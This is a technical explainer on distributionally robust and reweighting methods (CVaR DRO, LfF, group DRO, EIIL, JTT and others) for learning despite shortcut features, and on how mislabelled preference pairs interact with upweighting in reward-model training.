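A forgetting score, like JTT's error set, comes from an earlier run and then stays the same. One can instead choose the hard examples again at each step, using the model's current losses. This is the idea behind a form of distributionally robust optimisation known as CVaR DRO, after the "conditional value at risk". It minimises the average loss over the worst fraction α of the training examples. If ℓ_i is the loss on example i and there are n examples, the objective is

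the maximum of Σ q_i ℓ_i, over weights q_i that are at least 0, sum to 1 and do not exceed 1/(αn)

The maximum puts as much weight as the cap allows on the largest losses. If four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 2.1, and α = 0.5, the cap is 0.5, so the two largest losses each get a weight of 0.5. The objective is then 1.35, compared with an ordinary average of 0.75. With α = 1, the method is the same as ordinary training.

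If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, its average loss can't exceed the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. A low value of this objective therefore guarantees a low average training loss for every such group, including groups that nobody has identified.

The imaginary reward model from earlier detects only lists, and 65.5% of the labels in its data favour the list. With α = 0.2, as long as the model adds points for a list, the worst fifth of pairs all have labels that go against the list, so training lowers the bonus. If the bonus drops below zero, the worst fifth all have labels that favour the list, so training raises it again. The bonus settles at zero, as it does for any α up to 0.69. JTT can overshoot zero because its error set stays fixed when the model's errors change.

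In experiments by Liu and colleagues, CVaR DRO raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 5.9 points over ordinary training, compared with 16.2 for JTT. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 60.5% on CivilComments and 68.0% on MultiNLI, where the gain was 0.1 points.

To test whether the changing selection was responsible, Liu and colleagues ran JTT on Waterbirds and updated the error set during the second run, using the final model's mistakes. They retuned the settings for each update schedule.

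| Error set | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Updated every 10 passes | 89.2% | 77.1% |
| Updated every 20 passes | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| Updated every 30 passes | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| Updated every 50 passes | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Fixed | 93.3% | 86.7% |

On Waterbirds, updating the error set every 10 or 20 passes did a lot of harm, but updating it every 30 or 50 passes did as well as keeping it fixed, or slightly better. Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the set fixed appears to be critical, but the table only shows that frequent updates do harm. A likely reason is that the final model soon learns the conflicting images, which then drop out of the error set and lose their extra weight. If the model hasn't trained long enough to rely on the real feature, it can return to the shortcut.

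The examples that CVaR DRO selected fit this explanation. On Waterbirds, with α = 0.2, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the selected images during training, compared with 19% of JTT's error set. At some points the selection contained only 20% of all waterbirds on land, while JTT's error set contained nearly 90%. On CelebA, the best α was 0.00852, roughly the share of blond men in the data, so a perfect selection would have consisted entirely of blond men, but CVaR DRO selected only 13% of them. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the selection fell steadily during training.

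Slow updates are hardly an option for preference pairs, because a reward model that trains for one or two passes would finish before an update at the thirtieth. That leaves fixing the set in advance or making a new selection in every batch. Selecting by current loss also prioritizes the labels that contradict the model most strongly, and a larger share of those labels will be wrong as the reward model improves. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) found that distributionally robust methods did relatively poorly on large real datasets and were very unstable, and identified sensitivity to outliers as a direct cause.

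Another problem is that once a large network has trained long enough to fit every training example, even the average loss over the worst fraction α of examples is close to zero. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) offers this as a possible reason why one of two networks did about equally well with CVaR and ordinary training on a version of CIFAR-10 with uneven class sizes.

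### A partner that follows the shortcut on purpose

A single loss can't show why an example is hard, so *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) adds a second model for comparison. Its method, LfF, pushes a biased model towards whatever is easiest to learn, while training the main model with more weight on examples that are hard for the biased model.

Like JTT, LfF depends on the shortcut being easier to learn than the real feature. Nam and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, 99% of which had the colour usually paired with that digit. A network trained to name the digit reached only 50.3% accuracy on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour, the same correlation did almost no harm. In the digit task, the loss on aligned images quickly fell to zero,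 while the loss on conflicting images rose before it fell. In the colour task, the two groups' losses were almost indistinguishable, so LfF would have been unable to use them to pick out the conflicting images, though no correction was needed.

The biased model minimises a generalised cross-entropy loss instead of the usual one. Let p be the probability that it gives to the recorded label:

biased training loss = (1 − p^q) / q

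Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7. As q approaches zero, their loss becomes the ordinary loss, −log p. For larger q, the gradient is p^q times the ordinary gradient, so examples the model already gets right count for more. For a preference pair, p is σ(m), and the gradient weights change as follows.

| Margin m | Ordinary gradient weight | Gradient weight with q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
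| 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

The ratio of the bottom row to the top row falls from 7.4 to 1.8, so the exceptions counteract the shortcut much less. The imaginary model that sees only lists would learn a bonus of 0.64/(1 − q), or about 2.1 points instead of 0.64.

The main model uses ordinary losses, multiplied by a relative weight:

W = L_biased / (L_biased + L_main)

L_biased and L_main are the two models' ordinary losses on the example. W is above one half when the biased model has the higher loss and below one half when the main model does. A method for multimodal reward models uses the same weight.

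Since W can't exceed 1, LfF gives less weight to easy examples rather than more to hard ones. The two approaches are equivalent because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which model minimises the total loss. For example, giving hard examples six times their weight has the same effect as giving easy ones a sixth of theirs. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues describe a filtering method, AFLITE, that removes easy examples altogether and significantly lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. By contrast, FocalPO, a variant of DPO, reduces the weight of misranked pairs.

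On the coloured digits, LfF raised accuracy on the balanced test set from 35.3% to 63.4% when 99.5% of the training images were aligned, and from 77.6% to 85.4% when 95% were. On photographs where the shortcut was a type of visual distortion, it raised accuracy by about 14 points at 99.5% and 15 at 95%. Even the weakest of these shortcuts agrees with the label far more often than length or list structure does in preference data.

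LfF needed the biased loss to improve on ordinary training. On the digits with 99% aligned images, it reached 74.0% with a biased partner, but 49.9%, no better than ordinary training, when the partner trained with the ordinary loss. A partner with the ordinary loss also learns something about the digits themselves, so its losses are closer to the main model's and the relative weights are less informative.

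Liu and colleagues measured LfF's worst-group accuracy at 78.0% on Waterbirds, 77.2% on CelebA, 70.2% on MultiNLI and 58.8% on CivilComments. Its average gain over ordinary training was 9.8 points, more than CVaR DRO's but well below JTT's. Idrissi and colleagues later tuned ordinary training better, and it beat both LfF and CVaR DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, so part of these gains probably reflects a weak baseline.

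### The relative weight on correct and wrong labels

The relative weight of a wrongly labelled pair changes once the main model has memorised the label. The losses below are invented to illustrate this. The last two columns show a pair's gradient weight in the main model, which is 1 − e^(−L_main) in ordinary training and W times that amount in LfF.

| Pair | L_biased | L_main | W | Gradient weight, ordinary | Gradient weight, LfF |
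|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-conflicting, correct label | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Mislabelled, neither model fits it | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| The same pair, memorised by the main model | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The conflicting pair and the mislabelled pair both have a loss of 2.0 under the biased model. The main model's loss can separate them if that model has learned what makes a response better and has not yet fitted the wrong label. LfF then gives the conflicting pair a relative weight of 0.80 and the mislabelled pair 0.50. This improves on JTT, which would give both the same λ. But the mislabelled pair still has more influence on the next update, at 0.43 against 0.31, because its loss under the main model is much higher. LfF reduces the ratio of its influence to the conflicting pair's from 2.2 to 1.4.

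Once the main model has memorised the wrong label, the relative weight rises to 0.95. The immediate effect is small because there is little loss left to reduce. But if later updates weaken the fit and the loss climbs back to 0.5, the pair has a relative weight of 0.80, the same as the conflicting pair in the first row, so LfF helps to preserve the mistake.

The main model should therefore train long enough to learn more than the shortcut, but not so long that it memorises individual labels. At the start, both models have a loss of about 0.69 on every pair, so all the relative weights are about one half. Training for a single pass avoids most of the risk of memorisation, because the main model has never trained on a pair when the method computes its weight. However, each weight then depends on only one loss measurement from each model. Nam and colleagues trained for 50 to 200 passes and smoothed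 each example's loss over successive passes, which is impossible when each pair appears only once.

Reward models can memorise pairs with correct labels too. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. They compared the average probability the models gave the recorded label when the pair was in the training data and when it was absent. For most pairs it was high in both cases, and large differences were rare. In one of their two datasets, the responses came from 21 chatbots, and the reward models had learned to favour the style of some of them. When a favoured chatbot lost, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and substantially worse on pairs they had not. Verhoeven and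 colleagues conclude that the models memorised these exceptions.

LfF would also give such a pair a high relative weight, because the main model's loss on it would be low and the biased model's loss high, even though the main model had not learned to judge new pairs of its kind. A developer could guard against this by computing L_main with a model that had not trained on the pair, as Verhoeven and colleagues did for their comparison, but that would take several training runs.

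## Can hidden groups be inferred first and then protected?

CVaR DRO and LfF weight each training example by its own losses, so a single mislabelled example can get a high weight. Averaging the loss over a whole group reduces the influence of any one label. Group DRO, compared with JTT earlier, does this but needs data already sorted into groups. Several methods try to get the same protection without group labels by guessing the groups first.

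### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version of group DRO that works with large networks. Let L_g(θ) be the average training loss on group g for a model with parameters θ. Group DRO looks for the parameters that

minimise, over θ, the maximum over groups g of L_g(θ)

Training only on the current worst group at each step can be unstable. The algorithm instead gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and adjusts them gradually. Each step goes as follows:

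1. Take a training example (in practice, a small batch) and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the example's loss, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 1.4 and 0.4, and η is 0.1. If the losses stay the same, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12 after 20 updates per group. In practice, the extra weight lowers the first group's loss, and the weights shift back if the second group's loss becomes the higher of the two.

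The imaginary reward model that detects only lists shows how group DRO differs from a fixed λ. One group contains the 65.5% of pairs whose label favours the list, and the second contains the other 34.5%. The second group has the higher loss when the bonus for lists is positive, and the first does when it is negative, so group DRO settles at a bonus of zero. Each group then has half the total weight, so a pair in the smaller group counts 1.9 times as much as a pair in the larger one. Someone using JTT would have to find this λ by trial and error.

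Adjusting group weights during training can work much better than fixing them in advance. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often, which amounts to using fixed weights. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training. Group DRO, which adjusts the weights during training, reached 77.7%. The fixed weights seem to have made the model fit the rarest group at the expense of the others.

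Like CVaR DRO, group DRO has little loss left to upweight once a network has memorised its training data. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy at that point was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, group DRO reached 88.3% and ordinary training only 25.0%. A reward model trained for a single pass should mostly avoid this problem.

### Ways to guess the groups

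A network trained only to predict classes often represents unlabelled subgroups differently internally. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses these differences to infer groups in a method called GEORGE. It trains an ordinary model, takes the features from the layer before the output, compresses them to fewer dimensions and clusters the examples of each class separately. An automatic criterion sets the number of clusters. GEORGE then trains a new model using group DRO, with the clusters as groups. It uses no group labels, even for choosing its settings.

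On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%. In every run, one cluster contained about nine in ten of the waterbirds on land, but these birds made up only about a fifth of the cluster. JTT's error set was no less pure, since about 26% of the waterbirds in it were on land.

The quality of the clusters depends on the features. On CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues replaced the model's own features with those of a network pretrained on a very large set of images. This raised the share of blond men in the best-matching cluster from 14% to 93%, and worst-group accuracy from 53.7% to 87.3%. On the other datasets, the original features worked better.

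*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) splits the data to expose the first model's shortcut. Suppose the first model classifies birds entirely by background. If one part of the data contains the birds on matching backgrounds and the other contains the rest, the model is always right in the first part and always wrong in the second. An invariant feature has the same relationship with the label in every part of the data, so the background is not invariant. EIIL searches for the split that violates invariance as much as possible.

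To measure the violation, it multiplies the first model's outputs by a number w. If the model's predictions suit a part of the data, moving w slightly away from 1 should hardly change the loss there. Let q_i be the probability that example i belongs to a given part, let ℓ_i(w) be its loss after the multiplication, and let N be the number of examples. With the first model fixed, EIIL chooses the q_i to

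maximise | d/dw (1/N) Σ q_i ℓ_i(w) | at w = 1

It then trains a new model on the resulting parts, using group DRO or a method that penalises violations of invariance directly. Creager and colleagues prove, for a simple case with binary features, that if the first model relies only on the shortcut, the best split separates examples whose label agrees with the shortcut from those whose label doesn't. On Waterbirds, EIIL put most of the birds on mismatched backgrounds in the same part. Group DRO then reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, versus 60.3% for ordinary training.

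EIIL can fail when the first model has learned the real feature. Creager and colleagues tested this on coloured digits by changing the share of training labels they flipped at random. With 25% flipped, the digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time and its colour about 85% of the time, so ordinary training relied on colour. It scored 13.8% on a test where the colour correlation was reversed, while EIIL scored 68.4% out of a possible 75%. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so ordinary training did well. EIIL did badly because the first model's errors no longer pointed to colour.

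Preference data is probably closer to the second case, because length predicts the labels only weakly and a well-trained reward model likely uses much more than length.

A small number of group labels can make the guessed groups much more accurate. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA; Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to predict the shortcut feature, such as the background, from a few labelled examples. The network also learns from its own confident predictions on unlabelled examples. Because it becomes confident about common groups first, SSA sets a separate confidence threshold for each group so that each contributes about the same number of examples. Group DRO then trains on the predicted groups.

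SSA reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.2% for group DRO with the true groups in the same tests. With a tenth of the validation labels, SSA still reached 88.9%, although its predictor trained on only 58 labelled images, six of them from the worst group. With a twentieth of the labels, SSA reached 87.1% and JTT, which uses the labels only to choose its settings, reached 76.0%. However, someone has to know what the shortcut is before they can label it.

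### Retraining only the last layer

If a small part of the data has group labels, correcting only the last layer may be enough. Nguyen and colleagues' method, CROIS, trains a network without group labels and then uses group DRO to retrain only its final linear layer, on group-labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on. On Waterbirds, with 30% of the training images reserved for the second stage, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% when they retrained the last layer and 79.8% when they retrained the whole network. When they retrained the last layer on images the network had already trained on, worst-group accuracy was 75.2%.

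The table compares the methods on Waterbirds. The figures for ordinary training are the ones published alongside each method's result.

| Method | Group labels it uses | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | None | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| EIIL | Validation set, to choose settings | 60.3% | 78.7% |
| JTT | Validation set, to choose settings | 72.6% | 86.7% |
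| SSA | Validation set, to predict groups and choose settings | 72.6% | 89.0% |
| CROIS | Validation set, to retrain the last layer and choose settings | 69.8% | 90.9% |
| Group DRO | All training and validation examples | 63.7% | 91.4% |

Methods with more information about the groups generally did better. GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose to 83.3% when the validation data contained more of the rare groups, still without any group labels. But Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from ordinary training, which is higher than any of these results for GEORGE or EIIL, so the gains of those two methods may be due in large part to weak baselines.

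Combining last-layer training with guessed groups has had mixed results. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) tested this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Zhang and Ré divided the Waterbirds training images by whether CLIP classified them correctly before any training on the task. They then trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features, balancing the two groups by either dropping images from the larger one or repeating images from the smaller one. With one version of CLIP, worst-group accuracy was 63.9% after dropping images and 51.3% after repeating them, compared with 7.9% for an ordinary linear classifier. With a larger version, it was 51.9% after dropping images and 65.9% after repeating them, the same as the ordinary classifier.

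### From image groups to groups of pairs

These experiments all used classification, so their application to preference pairs has to rest on reasoning about the loss. Last-layer methods have a natural counterpart, because a reward model typically computes its score as a weighted sum of a language model's features. If φ stands for the features of a response and w for the weights of the final layer, the margin is

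m = w · d, where d = φ(preferred response) − φ(other response)

The same difference, d, can replace the image features that GEORGE clusters. It has to be computed as preferred minus rejected, because the order in which a file stores the two responses is arbitrary. Features that the responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, will partly cancel out.

Imagine that the features measure only quality and length. There are then four kinds of pair.

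| Pair | Quality difference in d | Length difference in d |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, correct label | + | + |
| Conflicting, correct label | + | − |
| Aligned, flipped label | − | − |
| Conflicting, flipped label | − | + |

A model that scores only by length can't distinguish the second and third kinds. Clustering could separate them by quality, but only if the features already represent quality well. Real features have many more dimensions, so the clusters might instead reflect the subject or format of the responses. Pairs with nearly identical responses, such as two code solutions that differ by one bug, would have a d close to zero and might form their own cluster.

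Better clusters could make group DRO more harmful. Flipping a label reverses d, so a cluster of flipped aligned pairs would mirror the cluster of correctly labelled ones. If the model gives a pair in one cluster a margin of m, it gives the mirrored pair in the other a margin of −m. The larger of the two losses is smallest when m is zero, so group DRO would push the model towards no preference between good and bad answers.

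The other option is to split the pairs by whether the first-pass model agrees with the label. EIIL's objective leads to the same split. Multiplying a reward model's scores by w changes the loss on a pair to −log σ(wm). The derivative of this loss at w = 1 is

−m × (1 − σ(m))

It is negative for correctly ranked pairs, which have a positive margin, and positive for misranked pairs, which have a negative one. The two kinds cancel when mixed, so the split that violates invariance most separates them completely. The misranked pairs are JTT's error set. Creager and colleagues found the same split on CivilComments, where a simplified version of EIIL divided the comments into the first model's errors and non-errors.

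The error set then becomes a "group" that includes every pair whose flipped label the first-pass model contradicts. If the model ranked all pairs correctly, the group would contain only pairs with flipped labels.

Even a modest flip rate can introduce a new bias. For example, 600 of 1,000 pairs might be aligned with length and 400 might conflict with it, with 10% of the labels flipped in each set. If the first-pass model ranks by length, the two groups are as follows.

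| Group | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass model contradicts the label | 360 conflicting | 60 aligned | 14% |
| First-pass model agrees with the label | 540 aligned | 40 conflicting | 7% |

Now suppose the final model can recognise both quality and length, and adds a points to the better response and b points to the longer one. Ordinary training on all 1,000 pairs gives a = 2.20 and b = 0, so the model has no length bias to correct. Group DRO on the two groups gives a = 2.20 and b = −0.44, so it penalises length. The first group has the higher loss because more of its labels are wrong. Every label in that group favours the shorter response, so a penalty on length reduces its loss. Without the flipped labels, group DRO would also leave b at zero.

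Knowing the shortcut wouldn't prevent this. If SSA predicted perfectly which response was longer and then crossed that prediction with the recorded label, it would produce the same two groups.

### When the worst group is the noisiest

Some groups have a high loss even under the best possible model. If a fraction η of a group's labels are flipped at random, its average loss can't fall below

−η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η)

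unless the model memorises individual labels. With 20% of labels flipped, this minimum is 0.50, while the loss on a group with clean, predictable labels can approach zero. Disputed pairs have the same problem. If two in three careful annotators would choose the same response, the minimum is 0.64. Sohoni and colleagues call the lowest worst-group error that any model could achieve a task's inherent hardness, and they distinguish it from errors due to a group's rarity, which group DRO can reduce. Group DRO only compares losses, so it can't tell the two causes apart.

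Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, demonstrated the problem with a small experiment. They generated examples with two random features and labelled each by whether its features added up to more than zero. The same rule applied to all three groups, which had 450, 450 and 100 examples. They then flipped 20% of the training labels in the first group and trained a linear classifier, which was too simple to memorise the wrong labels.

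The first group's loss stayed above the others' throughout training, so group DRO ended up training only on that group and ignoring 550 clean examples, including the small group that most needed protection. On test data, its worst-group loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for an alternative that Piratla and colleagues propose. Group DRO's solution also varied much more between runs. In a similar test with handwritten digits and a deep network, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% for group DRO and 88.8% for the alternative.

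Since the label flips in this experiment were random, the noisy group still supported the right rule on average. Wrong labels in preference data may do more damage if they favour a particular kind of response, such as the longer one.

Very small groups can also receive too much weight. In another experiment by Piratla and colleagues, two groups had 499 examples each and a third had only two. Each group had a slightly different best rule, and the second group's was halfway between the other two. Group DRO split its weight equally between the first group and the two-example group, and its worst-group test loss was higher than the alternative's (0.77 against 0.59). A clustering method that creates many small groups of preference pairs would run the same risk.

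Piratla and colleagues also compared group DRO with ordinary training in five tests on real data (satellite images, tissue scans and online comments), using known groups. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on the comments from 56.0% to 70.0%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training in the other four tests, though in two of them the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. Three of those four used test data from outside the training domains.

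Their alternative, common gradient descent (CGD), favours groups whose updates also help the others. If g_i is the gradient of the loss on group i, CGD in its basic form raises the weight of groups for which

g_i · Σ_j g_j

is large, where the sum runs over all the groups. A cluster of flipped preference labels would pull against the correctly labelled pairs, so CGD should give it little weight. But correctly labelled conflicting pairs also pull against the aligned majority wherever the model relies on length. If the first-pass model hasn't yet learned much about quality, CGD might therefore reduce the weight of the pairs that could correct the shortcut. Bitrate-constrained DRO takes another approach and considers only groups that a simple rule can describe, which makes it harder for scattered wrong labels to form a group.

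## What does upweighting do to a pair whose label is wrong?

Group DRO's weights vary during training, so the damage from wrong labels depends on how the losses change. JTT's weight λ is fixed, so the effect is easier to calculate. A larger λ weakens every preference that the final model shares with the first-pass model, including the correct ones. If λ is too large for the flip rate, correct rankings reverse.

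### How λ shifts the margin

This result is a derivation from the weighted loss, not an experimental finding. Take one kind of pair, such as those in which the longer response is better, and suppose that the first-pass model ranks all of them the same way. Let p be the probability that a recorded label agrees with that ranking. Labels that agree count once, and labels that disagree count λ times. Let s be the final model's margin in favour of the response that the first-pass model chose. As with the imaginary model that detects only lists, training settles where the two pulls on s cancel:

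p × (1 − σ(s)) = λ(1 − p) × σ(s)

The solution is

s = log(p / (1 − p)) − log λ

The first term is the log-odds of agreement, or logit(p), which is what ordinary training would learn. Upweighting subtracts log λ from it. The margin changes sign, and the ranking reverses, when

λ > p / (1 − p)

The derivation assumes that the final model can give each kind of pair its own margin, and that the data contain enough pairs of each kind for the share of agreeing labels to be close to p. It also assumes that training reaches the lowest weighted loss and that neither model memorises individual labels.

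If the first-pass model ranks a kind of pair correctly, only wrong labels disagree with it. The share of labels that agree is then p = 1 − η, where η is the flip rate, and the threshold is (1 − η)/η. This threshold is 19 at a flip rate of 5%, 9 at 10%, 4 at 20% and 2.3 at 30%. If the first-pass model ranks the pairs wrongly, most labels disagree with it, and upweighting pushes the final model further towards the right answer.

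Disputed pairs have a low threshold too. If two in three careful annotators would choose the chatty reply, p is 2/3 and the threshold is 2. With λ = 6, the final model would favour the dry reply by 1.10 points, even though most of those annotators would choose the chatty one.

With the weights of 6, 50 and 100 that Liu and colleagues chose, the formula predicts reversals on two-class tasks when the flip rate is above about 14%, 2% and 1% respectively. Debatable examples should reverse first, even if no label is a mistake. With λ = 50, any example should reverse if fewer than 98% of labels would agree with the first model. Hair colour is debatable in some photographs, which may explain part of JTT's loss of average accuracy on CelebA.

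### An example with 10,000 pairs

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, the longer response is better in 7,000 of them, and 20% of labels are wrong regardless of length.

| Better response | Label names the longer response | Label names the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Longer (7,000 pairs) | 5,600 correct | 1,400 flipped |
| Shorter (3,000 pairs) | 600 flipped | 2,400 correct |

A first-pass model that always picks the longer response contradicts every label in the last column. Its error set therefore has 3,800 pairs, of which 2,400 are real shortcut conflicts and 1,400 (37%) have flipped labels. In the other 6,200 pairs, the longer response is labelled as preferred. Giving each pair in the error set a weight of 6,200/3,800 = 1.63 makes the total weight of the two groups equal, which removes the link between length and label.

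The formula gives the margins that a flexible final model would learn. A positive margin means that it ranks the better response higher.

| λ | Margin where the longer response is better | Margin where the shorter response is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 1.63 | 0.90 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.77 |
| 6 | −0.41 | 3.18 |
| 50 | −2.53 | 5.30 |

The better response gets 1.39 points for its quality whatever λ is, and the longer one loses log λ points. Above λ = 4, the length penalty is larger than the quality score, so the model always picks the shorter response. It is right on only 30% of pairs, compared with 70% for the model that always picked the longer one.

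In the first row, the model already ranks every pair correctly after ordinary training, so upweighting has no errors to correct. Upweighting can help only if the model still relies on length at that point, for example because it can't judge quality well.

Suppose the model can tell which response is longer but has only a rough cue to quality, which points to the better response 65% of the time. In 4,400 pairs the cue points to the shorter response, but the longer one is labelled better in 2,350 of them and the shorter one in only 2,050. In the other 5,600 pairs the cue points to the longer response, and the labels agree with it in 3,850 and disagree in 1,750. Ordinary training therefore teaches the model to choose the longer response whichever way the cue points.

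When λ is above 2,350/2,050 = 1.15, the model follows the cue in the first set of pairs. When λ is above 3,850/1,750 = 2.2, it goes against the cue in the second set. Between these values, the model follows the cue everywhere and gets 65% of both aligned and conflicting pairs right, whereas ordinary training gets all the aligned pairs right and all the conflicting ones wrong. Average accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, but worst-group accuracy rises from zero to 65%. A modest weight can therefore help even when more than a third of the error set is mislabelled. With no wrong labels, the useful range would be wider, from 1.26 to 4.33.

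### Why a better first model finds more wrong labels

A perfect first-pass model's error set would contain only flipped labels, 2,000 of them in this example. More generally, let a be the share of pairs that the first-pass model ranks correctly, and suppose that its mistakes are unrelated to the flips. The flipped share of the error set is then

aη / [aη + (1 − a)(1 − η)]

With 10,000 pairs and η = 0.2, this gives the following figures.

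| Pairs the first-pass model ranks correctly | Size of error set | Flipped labels in it | Flipped share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3,800 | 1,400 | 37% |
| 80% | 3,200 | 1,600 | 50% |
| 90% | 2,600 | 1,800 | 69% |
| 100% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100% |

A better first model thus makes the error set smaller, but a larger share of it is mislabelled. Ranking examples by loss has the same problem. In *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, Oh et al. (2022) analysed an idealised two-class problem with very many informative features, where a linear classifier is almost perfect. They proved that if a fraction η of labels is flipped, the share of flipped labels among the fraction θ of examples with the highest loss is at least min(1, η/θ), minus a term that vanishes as the number of features grows. At a flip rate of 20%, nearly all of the tenth of examples with the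 highest loss would be mislabelled.

The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Suppose the same 2,000 flips fall only on conflicting pairs, perhaps because hurried annotators favour the longer response. Of the 3,000 conflicting pairs, 2,000 wrongly have the longer response marked as better, and 1,000 correctly have the shorter one marked as better. A first-pass model that always prefers the longer response fits the wrong labels, so its error set contains only the 1,000 correctly labelled pairs. Ordinary training would teach the model the wrong answer on conflicting pairs, and any λ above 2 would correct it. No λ would reverse the aligned pairs, because none of them are in the error set.

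### Tests with deliberately flipped labels

The tests below all involve classification or, in one case, predicting a quantity, and none uses a reward model. Oh and colleagues first used a small artificial dataset of 1,005 training points. An easy feature classified 1,000 of them correctly but misclassified the other five. They gave 20% of the points random labels, about half of which would be right by chance, so roughly 100 labels were wrong. They then ran JTT with 30 extra copies of its error set. The final classifier's boundary fit the five exceptions but not the majority. With about 10% of labels wrong, the formula's threshold is 9, so it predicts a reversal on the majority.

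Oh and colleagues also flipped labels at random in Waterbirds and CelebA, and used 50 extra copies of the error set for both datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Labels flipped | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, JTT | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.7% (96.9%) | 84.6% (86.5%) | 48.7% (95.2%) | 82.2% (91.5%) |
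| 10% | 64.8% (94.5%) | 56.5% (67.0%) | 47.7% (92.7%) | 74.8% (81.0%) |
| 20% | 64.9% (91.3%) | 6.0% (13.5%) | 48.0% (89.1%) | 24.5% (35.7%) |
| 30% | 62.9% (89.3%) | 2.7% (10.7%) | 48.5% (85.8%) | 15.1% (25.8%) |

Both tasks have two classes, so an average accuracy of 13.5% means that the classifier had learned the wrong answer for most images. JTT reversed on Waterbirds at a flip rate of 20%, as the formula predicts. With a weight of about 50, the formula also predicts a reversal at 10%, but this didn't happen on either dataset. On CelebA, JTT's worst-group accuracy at 10% was still 27 points above that of ordinary training. The CelebA results at 20% varied widely between runs, so perhaps only some of them reversed.

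Oh and colleagues took the training settings from earlier work on clean labels, so we can learn little from their results about how JTT would do with a smaller λ. Ordinary training changed far less, because it counted every wrong label only once.

LfF compares each example's loss under a biased model and a main model, but this doesn't reliably protect against wrong labels. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy stayed between 66% and 73% at every noise level. On CelebA, it fell from 78.8% to 8.0% when only 10% of labels were wrong, a noise level well below the one at which JTT collapsed.

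Oh and colleagues tested upweighting with errors already present in drug data, rather than artificial random flips. The task was to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein, and the labels were laboratory measurements, which vary with the conditions of the experiment. On one dataset, giving extra weight to the 500 examples with the highest loss raised the squared error in the worst group from 0.86 to 1.20. They attribute this to noisy measurements among those examples, but they didn't check the measurements individually.

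Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*, flipped varying shares of the labels in MultiNLI, a text dataset. JTT did poorly even at a low noise rate. MultiNLI has three classes, so if the flips divide evenly between the two wrong ones, the formula's threshold doubles to 2(1 − η)/η. With JTT's original λ of 6, a clear-cut sentence pair would reverse only at flip rates above 25%. If Wu and colleagues used a similar weight, JTT seems to have been more fragile than the formula implies. One likely reason is that many MultiNLI pairs are not clear-cut, as the large error set in the original JTT experiments suggests.

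Wu and colleagues' method, Q-Diversity, kept a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training and group DRO when labels were noisy. It trains a second network to sort the examples into two groups, with a penalty that keeps the mix of class labels similar in both. It then weights the groups as group DRO does, and blends existing examples and their labels to create new training examples. Averaging over groups and blending labels should both reduce the influence of a single wrong label, but the noise experiment didn't test these parts separately.

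### Noise in last-layer corrections

In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) tested methods that correct only the last layer of a network. The network had learned its features from clean labels, and only the data for retraining the last layer had noisy labels. One method, RAD, works like JTT but uses linear classifiers on the network's features, with a heavy penalty on the first classifier's parameters. The table gives RAD's worst-group accuracy at each flip rate, along with the candidate values of λ for tuning.

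| Dataset | Values of λ | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5, 10, 25, 50 | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
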